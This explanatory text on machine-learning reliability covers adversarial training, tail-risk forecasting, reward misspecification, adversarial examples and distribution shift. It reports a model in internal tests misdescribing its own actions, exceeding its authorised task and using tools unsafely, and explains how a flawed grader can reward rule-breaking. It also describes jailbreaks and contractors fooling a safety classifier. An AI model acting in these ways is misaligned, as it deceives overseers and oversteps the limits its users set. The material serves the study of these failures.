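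Lee and colleagues see this as an explanation of why jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) can work. If the features are still there, the right input may reactivate them. Their experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because they reactivated the features by changing weights, not by finding such prompts. They also suspect that the KL penalty made the changes so small and widely spread, so training without a penalty might alter a network differently.

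### Searching for rare failures

Developers can also look for failures and train on what they find, which is called adversarial training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make one kind of failure extremely rare this way. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to reject every continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier learned from labels rather than rewards, but developers who train on rewards also have to correct failures that rarely appear in ordinary data.

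The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Over three rounds, the researchers added examples meant to fool it: 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 machine-written paraphrases, and 4,904 that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested word substitutions. Afterwards, contractors needed 26 minutes to fool the classifier with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. Training on the handwritten examples and paraphrases also made the classifier better at catching the tool-assisted ones, so the correction spread to related failures.

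Performance on ordinary text did not measurably improve. The first and last versions of the classifier each missed two of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in the test set. Most of the reliability came from a very strict threshold, which rejected any continuation with more than about a 0.2% estimated probability of injury, including a quarter of the harmless ones. Reviewers still found the accepted text almost as good as unfiltered text. About 2.4% of the test excerpts were injurious before filtering, compared with roughly one in 37,000 of those the final version accepted.

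Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so this test would probably not have shown it if adversarial training had halved the rate.

The team had hoped to build a system in which nobody could find a failure. It later conceded that it had fallen well short and that its first public account had been too positive. One researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a continuation in which a character dies violently, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and the team suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise their style. A larger classifier would probably have done much better, and the team thought retraining more often on more blatant failures would also have helped. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check.

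### Forecasting what training has missed

By the 3/n rule, it takes about 66 million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 4.5 in 100 million. Jones and colleagues need far fewer prompts for their forecasts because they extrapolate from the riskiest ones.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. It roughly indicates how risky the worst of n prompts will be. The researchers assume that for large n

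−ln Q(n) = c / nᵏ

and estimate the constants c and k from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test. Suppose Q(100) is e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion, and Q(1,000) is e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in n then halves −ln Q. The forecast is 0.7% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 8% for the worst of 100,000 and 29% for the worst of a million. A test with 1,000 prompts would very likely show no failure, although a wide release would run into prompts that often cause one.

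To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities rather than just the highest. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

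The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption. It also needs a probability for every prompt, and estimating each one can take many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. If the steered version gives an answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth. Developers could also use these samples for further training.

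### Where more reward training stops helping

More computation does not necessarily remove the failures that remain. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors (GPU-hours) to study how the results of reward training improve with its length. In the main experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The share of correct answers after computation C closely followed an S-shaped curve:

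R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the amount of computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling for their best method was 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. About 39% of answers would stay wrong however long training went on, according to the fit. If B is 2, close to the fitted value, ten times M is enough for 99% of the possible gain.

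The ceiling is an extrapolation, but a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the results up to 100,000. These runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot have caused the ceiling. Problems that the model never solves may account for part of it, because they give no gradient, but the experiments do not isolate their effect.

The formula and its ceiling apply only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reward-training computation. A limit of 0.61 for one model is therefore compatible with the near-perfect score that GPT-6 Astra later reached on much harder mathematics.

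### When the reward itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the grader gives bad answers low rewards. If it rewards them instead, the same formula for the optimum makes them more likely. Suppose the grader checks only whether a task got finished, and the unwanted answer finishes it by breaking a rule. If that answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, then with a penalty weight of 0.1, its odds at the optimum are about 22,000 times what they were before. Its probability rises from 0.1% to 96%.

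Even a grader that overlooks the unwanted answer only half the time reduces the average reward gap from 1 to 0.5, which leaves the failure about 150 times as common as it would be with an accurate grader.

More samples and updates reduce the failures that training has not yet removed, but they make failures that the reward favours more common until someone corrects the reward. Accuracy scores that favour guessing over "I don't know" are a mild example of such a reward.

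A recent case may involve both kinds of failure. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and it tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* added that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also attributed the decision to the model's failure to meet safety standards.

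These reports, all from 28 and 29 September, give no failure rates and do not describe the rewards used in training. The increase in deceptive behaviour suggests that the failures were not all left over from the base model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also described a trade-off. According to Mint, the new model gave up less readily on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A reward for finishing hard tasks could encourage both persistence and unauthorised actions if the grader missed cases where the model should have asked for permission. But a more capable and persistent model also has more opportunities to overstep its instructions, so a flawed reward is only one possible explanation. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", so it is unclear whether further training could reduce the failures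 to a level OpenAI would accept.

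## How a tiny error rate can leave failures close to every input

Training can make failures extremely rare while leaving them close to ordinary inputs. A network may answer correctly on millions of random test inputs even though a slight change to almost any of them would make it wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, using a search program, so that the network gets it wrong. In image classifiers, the best-known case, a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, even when the network has excellent clean accuracy (the share of correct outputs on unaltered test inputs).

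Part of the explanation is that, in a space with many dimensions, a region can contain almost none of the points and still lie close to nearly all of them.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this on an artificial task with a known right answer for every input. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, given as a list of 500 numbers. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on. The task has no noise, and checking whether a point's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 solves it perfectly.

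"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained for a million updates on 50 new points each time, or 50 million in all. The network made no mistakes on 10 million random test points from each sphere. By the 3/n rule, its error rate on each sphere is below about 3 in 10 million.

Next they searched for errors. The search started at a random point on the inner sphere and took small steps in the direction that raised the loss. After each step it rescaled the point to length 1, which put it back on the sphere, so the correct label never changed. It stopped at the first point that the network got wrong. The average distance from the starting point to this error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

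The researchers drew flat slices through the centre of the spheres to see what these errors looked like. On a random slice, the network's decision boundary was almost a perfect circle between the two spheres. On a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere. Random test points almost never fall on such a slice, so the test missed these errors.

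The number of dimensions matters a lot. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors after training, though it may have missed some.

### Why almost every point is near an error

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on this task have to be close to most points unless they are extraordinarily rare. If a model's accuracy on the inner sphere is p and the space has n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

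Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33.

Suppose a model gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. If the errors were scattered in small specks, nearly every point would have one nearby. An older theorem in geometry shows that errors covering this much of the sphere are farthest from a random point, on average, when they form a single round cap, like the ice around a pole.

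Even this cap reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/500 and a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. A random point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates and roughly follows a normal distribution with this standard deviation. The top 1% of points begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or 0.104. That is a latitude of 6 degrees, whereas a cap covering 1% of the Earth's surface begins at 78 degrees. Most points are within 0.05 of the equator, so on average they are only about 0.10 from the cap.

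| Error rate on the inner sphere | Φ⁻¹(accuracy) | Greatest average distance to an error, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.27 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million makes errors 10,000 times rarer but only doubles their distance.

The proof depends only on the model's error rate, so it applies to any classifier. Gilmer and colleagues compared the limit with results from 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. The network in the main experiment fell somewhat short of it. At an error rate of 3 in 10 million, the formula allows an average distance of up to about 0.22, but the search found 0.18.

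### A perfect solution, found and lost

The limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero, and one of the three designs achieved this. Its hidden units square their inputs, which suits a task about distances. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the network computes

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the sum is above 1. The z values are the rotated coordinates, and the coefficients a₁ to a₅₀₀ depend on the weights. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. On the outer sphere it is 1.69 times such an average, because 1.3² is 1.69. The network is therefore right at every point if and only if all 500 coefficients are between 1/1.69, or 0.592, and 1.

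When training used new points at every update, all the coefficients ended up in this range, so gradient descent had found a solution with no errors and no adversarial examples on either sphere. This is stronger evidence than the tank classifier that training doesn't always leave errors, because the task has 500 dimensions and the network learned it from examples. But this network's design fitted the problem unusually well. The more conventional network in the main experiment was trained on just as many points and still had errors.

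When trained on only a million points, the squaring network also made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many (325 and 394 of the 500) and for the estimated error rate (10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹), though either rate is far too low for a test of that size to detect.

Wrong coefficients can still produce right answers. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.392. All 500 are out of range, but their average is 0.796, the middle of the range. A random point's squared length splits almost evenly between the two groups of coordinates, so on the inner sphere its sum is close to 0.796 and the network classifies it correctly. The network errs there only if more than 75% of the squared length falls in the coordinates with coefficient 1.2, which happens for fewer than one random point in a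 million billion. Yet moving a typical point 0.26 along the sphere is enough to cause an error.

A network can make no errors in a test even when it is too small to solve the task perfectly. In 2,000 dimensions, a squaring network with 1,000 hidden units has only half as many as zero error requires. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

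Another run started the squaring network at a perfect solution and continued training, apparently with the limited set of examples. At first, the network gave points on the inner sphere a 0.16% probability of being on the outer one, and points on the outer sphere a 99.94% probability. It made no mistakes, but its loss was still above zero, so the gradient kept changing the weights. The average loss on test points fell, while the loss at the worst points rose quickly. After 1,000 updates, the search could find adversarial examples again.

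Training does not prevent this, because the network's output on a typical point depends on the average of many coefficients, so a few coefficients can drift out of range with almost no effect on the average loss. A procedure that stopped once every answer was right would have kept the perfect solution, but test scores alone could not have distinguished that solution from one with hidden errors.

### From spheres to photographs

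The theorem does not carry over directly to photographs, because nobody can write down their distribution. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues showed that no equally tight limit holds. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. It should be possible to push errors on MNIST much farther from the images without lowering the error rate.

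In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues connected error rates with distances in a different way. They added random noise to an image, measured how often the network misclassified the noisy copies, and used that rate to predict the distance from the clean image to the nearest error.

For a classifier with a flat boundary, the prediction is exact:

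distance to the nearest error = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the image, and μ is the error rate on the noisy copies. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image.

The noisy copies are much farther away. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. Random noise spreads over all directions, and only the small part that points towards the boundary can cause an error. An attacker puts the whole change in that direction, so a change 24 times shorter can succeed.

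The formula still worked well for deep networks, whose boundaries are not flat. Ford and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for most images the nearest error that a search could find was about where the formula predicted. In one case, they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong answer counted, the search found an error at only 0.024. The formula is a rough guide to how close errors are, but the frequency of one wrong answer is little help in estimating the distance to another.

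These results help explain adversarial examples, but they don't explain why networks make errors in noise. Those errors are also hard to eliminate. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise. The errors on new images are mostly estimation error, since the network fit its training data almost perfectly.

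One MNIST network was an exception. It had learned to resist small changes to its inputs without making fewer errors in noise. Its boundary was far from flat, so the formula did not apply.

### Fragile features and overlapping classes

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), arguing that networks learn patterns that help to predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change. In one experiment, they altered photographs slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, such as a dog for a cat. They labelled the altered photographs with the mistaken classes and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary test photographs much better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. This would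 also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile patterns.

The spheres provide a simple example of such a pattern. In 2,000 dimensions, according to Gilmer and colleagues, a classifier could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. The squared length of the remaining coordinates reliably indicates which sphere a random point is on, but an attacker can change it by moving some of the length into the ignored coordinates.

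The two accounts are compatible here, but they suggest different relationships between robustness and accuracy. On the spheres, pushing errors farther away requires a lower error rate. If fragile patterns help a network classify ordinary photographs, a network that has to ignore those patterns should lose some accuracy on unaltered images. So far, the results on photographs are closer to the second prediction. Ford and colleagues point out that this need not contradict the geometric theorems, because current networks may not have reached the theorems' limits.

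In both accounts, better learning could in principle remove the errors, but sometimes it cannot, even when the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. Suppose 80% of water tanks read 10 °C or −10 °C and the other 20% read 0.5 °C or −0.5 °C, with liquid and frozen tanks equally common in each group. A classifier that labels tanks above 0 °C liquid and tanks below 0 °C frozen makes no mistakes on these readings. But an attacker who can shift each reading by half a degree can make every tank in the second group read exactly 0 °C. Any classifier must give all of those tanks the same label, so it gets half of them wrong, which is at least 10% of all the tanks.

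*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues and proves a general version of this argument for two equally common classes. The attacker pairs inputs from one class with inputs from the other that a permitted change can make indistinguishable. Any classifier, whatever its training method, must then be wrong on at least half of the paired inputs, because the altered input could have come from either class.

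How much this matters depends on the size of the permitted changes. On the spheres, which are 0.3 apart, an attacker must move points by at least 0.15 to make the two classes meet. One of Dohmatob's explicit limits, for classes whose inputs cluster around a centre, applies only if the permitted change is at least as large as the distance between the two centres. Such a change to a photograph would usually be easy to see, so the result limits how robust any classifier can be but doesn't explain why today's networks fail after changes that no person would notice.

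Even so, the changes to images that researchers allow in standard tests can sometimes mislead people too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier work in which robustness levels off near 90%, partly for this reason.

### Training on attacked images

For the adversarial training of their injury classifier, Ziegler and colleagues relied mainly on people to find failures. With images, a program can search for a harmful change at every update. Training then minimises the average of

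max loss(x + δ, label), over all changes δ with size at most ε

where x is a training image and ε is the largest change allowed. The program usually looks for the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the image in small steps that raise the loss and, whenever a step goes beyond ε, moves the image back to the permitted range. SGD then updates the weights using the altered image and the correct label.

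The method takes a lot of computation because every step of the search needs another gradient. *Generalist++* (2025) therefore used three steps per image instead of ten when training on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also trained networks with three-step searches but tested them with 100-step ones. A short search may miss the worst change, in which case the network never learns to resist it.

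Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. The standard test is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary networks misclassify almost every image under such attacks.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The most robust network on each dataset was from 2024 and had the following results.

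| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training thus prevents most of the failures that such attacks would otherwise cause, but it lowers clean accuracy. Part of the gap between robust networks and the best ordinary ones is due to differences in design, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure for the exact one was available.

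Small networks do worse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with a 2020 method reached 81.1% clean accuracy and 50.1% robust accuracy. Newer methods can improve both kinds of accuracy slightly. *Generalist++* raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

Larger scale also helps, but slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs to estimate how accuracy on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images depends on model size, data and computation. It predicts that current approaches would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human performance. This forecast assumes that only the scale changes, so a better method could need far less time.

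Robust accuracy can also overstate how robust a network is, because an attack may miss errors that a stronger one would find. According to RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the robust networks, a stronger attack lowers the 44.8% on CIFAR-100 to 42.3%. The other two figures in the table may also be too high, because they come from networks with the same kind of defence.

Some earlier defences failed completely. They made the gradient too small to guide a search for errors, but they did not remove the errors. Ford and colleagues found that several of these defences did not reduce errors in random noise either, so a simple noise test could have shown that they did not work.

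Training a network to resist one kind of change can also make it less resistant to another. On CIFAR-10 images with greatly altered contrast, an adversarially trained network was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary one.

### Proving that no small change can matter

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the network's answer to a given input. It therefore covers attacks within that size that nobody has invented yet.

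One type of certificate depends on how quickly a network's score can change. If moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than K × d, then K is a Lipschitz constant of the network. Suppose the network decides between two classes by whether its score f(x) is positive or negative. To change the answer, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, which requires a change of at least

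|f(x)| / K

For the tank classifier, the score is w × x and K is the size of w, so this distance is the reading's distance from zero. At 2 °C, no change of less than 2 degrees can alter the answer. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the gap between the top score and each of the others.

It is hard to find a small enough K for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but usually one that is far too large. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, even if the whole network never stretches any distance nearly that much. The certified distance then shrinks to almost nothing. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that never increase distances, so that K is 1 by design. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these methods, points out that a certificate then takes only one pass through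 the network. The network must still be trained to give correct answers with a large margin.

Randomised smoothing can certify ordinary networks without a known K. A program adds noise to many copies of an image, classifies them with the network and returns the most common answer. The formula that Ford and colleagues used for errors in noise also gives the certified distance. If the network gives the same answer to 99% of all possible noisy copies with σ = 0.1, no change to the image shorter than 0.23 can alter the most common answer. The program can only sample some of these copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

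*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the first approach up to networks with as many as two billion parameters and compared them with earlier networks, including BRONet (Lai et al., 2025). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate for the stated distance.

| Network | Dataset | Certified distance | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
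|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026), trained for distance 1 | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

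These figures are not comparable with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, because the guarantees cover much smaller changes than the attacks do. The certified distance is the length of the change over the whole image. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, that length is 1.74, about twelve times the smaller distance in the table.

For a given distance, certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of test images the network gets right under the worst possible attack, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. Robust accuracy is an upper limit on the same share. LipNeXt misclassifies 7.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It classifies another 11.0% correctly, but they have no certificate at a distance of 0.14.

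Certified accuracy has improved with larger networks and has not yet reached a clear ceiling. On a set of 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 40.5% to 51.7%.

For a particular input, a certificate can prove that no change shorter than a certified distance will alter the network's answer. No test can rule out that kind of failure completely. But a wrong answer can have a certificate too, and the certificate doesn't cover larger changes. Fog or a slight turn of the camera, for example, can change thousands of pixels by large amounts.

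## Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

Fog and a turned camera are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those in its training distribution. Such inputs arise in ordinary use because the world varies more than the training data do. How well a network performs on them depends on the rule it has learned, and a low average loss does not determine that rule. Two rules that agree on almost every training example have almost the same loss, even if they disagree on most inputs from outside the training distribution.

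### An easy feature and a better one

Suppose each water tank has an indicator light as well as a thermometer. In 99% of the tanks, the light is on when the water is liquid and off when it is frozen. The other 1% are all at one site, where an electrician wired the lights backwards. The thermometer is always on the right side of zero, but its signal is weak. The light enters the classifier as +1 or −1 and the temperature as +0.1 or −0.1:

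score = a × light + b × temperature

A positive score means "liquid". The margin is therefore a + 0.1b for an ordinary tank and −a + 0.1b for a tank at the miswired site.

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses all the tanks for every update. Every margin is then zero at the start, so every slope has size 0.5. The first update raises a by (0.99 − 0.01) × 0.5 = 0.49 times the step size and b by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, this gives a = 0.049 and b = 0.005. The classifier now gets 99% of the tanks right, but it gets every tank at the miswired site wrong.

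As a grows, the gradient from the ordinary tanks shrinks. While b is still small, a levels off near 4.6 (the logarithm of 99), where the gradients from the two groups of tanks cancel out. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.056, and the push on b has fallen from 0.05 to 0.002. The thermometer eventually outweighs the light when 0.1b exceeds a, but this takes about 160,000 updates. Without the light, a single update would be enough, because any positive b gives the right answer for every tank.

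Until then, an ordinary test shows an error rate of 1%, while the error rate at the miswired site is 100%. If half the tanks in use had miswired lights, the classifier would be wrong half the time. If the training set contained no miswired tanks, even unlimited training would not help, because every example would increase a ten times as much as b. So a would stay ten times as large, and the light would outweigh the thermometer by 100 to 1.

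*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Once the more frequent features have lowered the loss, little gradient remains for learning the others. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues showed that the harm can be permanent when training includes weight decay, which keeps the weights finite. They proved that strengthening the stronger of two features lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof applies to two-class problems and very wide networks, whose output is almost linear in the parameters, and it requires that the examples link the two features.

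Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in ordinary networks. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to tell blond from dark hair in about 162,000 photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men, so a man's face was a good clue to dark hair. The network's average accuracy was 94.6%, but its accuracy on blond men was only 40.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large output scores, so that growing more confident in the easy feature reduced the training loss by less. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose to 83.2%, and average accuracy fell to 91.6%.

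Out of 10,000 photographs with the same mix as the training set, about 85 would show blond men. The penalty would correct at least 36 errors on them but add more than 300 on other people, so the network with the shortcut has the lower average error rate. Whether the penalty is worth using depends on how much the errors on blond men matter, which the average loss does not measure.

Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation can also be useful, because it protects a network from overfitting when the strong feature keeps working on new inputs. To illustrate what happens when the feature stops working, they use a thought experiment from earlier work, in which a network learns from a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. Following the arrows gives zero loss on the book but is useless in a real game. The positions also contain information about how to play chess, but once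 the network follows the arrows, almost no gradient remains for learning from them.

### Equal scores, different rules

In the chess book, following the arrows and playing good chess fit the examples equally well, so testing on more pages of the same book could not distinguish them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other inputs.

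To look for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same design, data and settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones, so a developer who picked the best copy by the usual test would have been choosing almost at random with respect to accuracy on pixelated images.

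Even on ordinary images, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, they differed 51% of the time.

In a similar experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could therefore get a better or worse system by chance.

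More examples from the same distribution do little to remove this ambiguity, because the competing rules agree on most of them. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that check directly for the behaviour a user needs, such as equal accuracy on every type of camera. These tests can only cover differences that somebody has thought of.

### ImageNet, collected again

A shift can be too subtle to plan a stress test for. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new ImageNet test set that matched the old one. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They then tested a wide range of existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new images.

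Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain only about one point. Another suspect was that researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old test images over almost ten years, but the newest classifiers should then have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the better classifiers lost slightly less. A straight line fitted the results well:

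new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they included only the easiest candidate photographs, scores almost exactly matched the original ones. A small change in how people select photographs thus lowered scores by about as much as five years of progress had raised them.

Classifiers have improved since 2019. If the same line still applied, the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison, with 91.0% accuracy on the old images, would score about 81% on the new ones. This estimate extrapolates beyond the classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested, and recent networks learn from much broader data, so the actual gap may be smaller.

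### Average loss and the worst input

György and colleagues trace such failures to the goal of training. Statistical learning minimises the average loss over a distribution. Exact learning, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, requires the right answer on every valid input, so it minimises

the largest value of loss(x) over all valid inputs x

A model's loss on its worst input is the same as its worst average loss over all possible distributions, because a distribution can put all its weight on that input. A model that has learned a rule exactly therefore makes no errors under any distribution shift, as long as the inputs are valid and the rule stays the same.

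György and colleagues use a simple task to show how far apart the two goals can be. The input is two binary numbers of 50 digits each. Under one possible rule, the answer is "yes" if the left number is at least as large as the right one. Under another, it is "yes" only if the left number is larger. Both rules are linear classifiers that add up the digits with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, positive for the left number and negative for the right, and compare the total with zero.

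The rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal. For random digits, the probability of this is q = 1/2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The chance that n random examples contain no equal pair is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 1 − nq

which is at least one half as long as n is no larger than 1/(2q), or about 560 trillion. Without an equal pair, both rules give the same labels to all the examples, so whatever the learner returns is wrong for at least one of them. For one of the two rules, the learner therefore fails with a probability of at least one quarter.

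This argument applies to every method that learns from random examples, not only gradient descent. A method could favour one of the rules from the start, but the usual networks don't. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the answers turns "at least as large" into "larger". A standard fully connected network, with suitable random starting weights, treats all input positions and both labels alike, so it is equally likely to find either rule from the corresponding data. György and colleagues prove that such networks need exponentially many random examples to learn even one specific rule of this kind exactly.

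The wrong rule fails on only about one in 10¹⁵ random inputs, so its average error rate is almost zero. But if a bank used the comparison to decide whether an account covers a withdrawal, a case that almost never occurred in training would come up every day, because customers often withdraw their entire balance.

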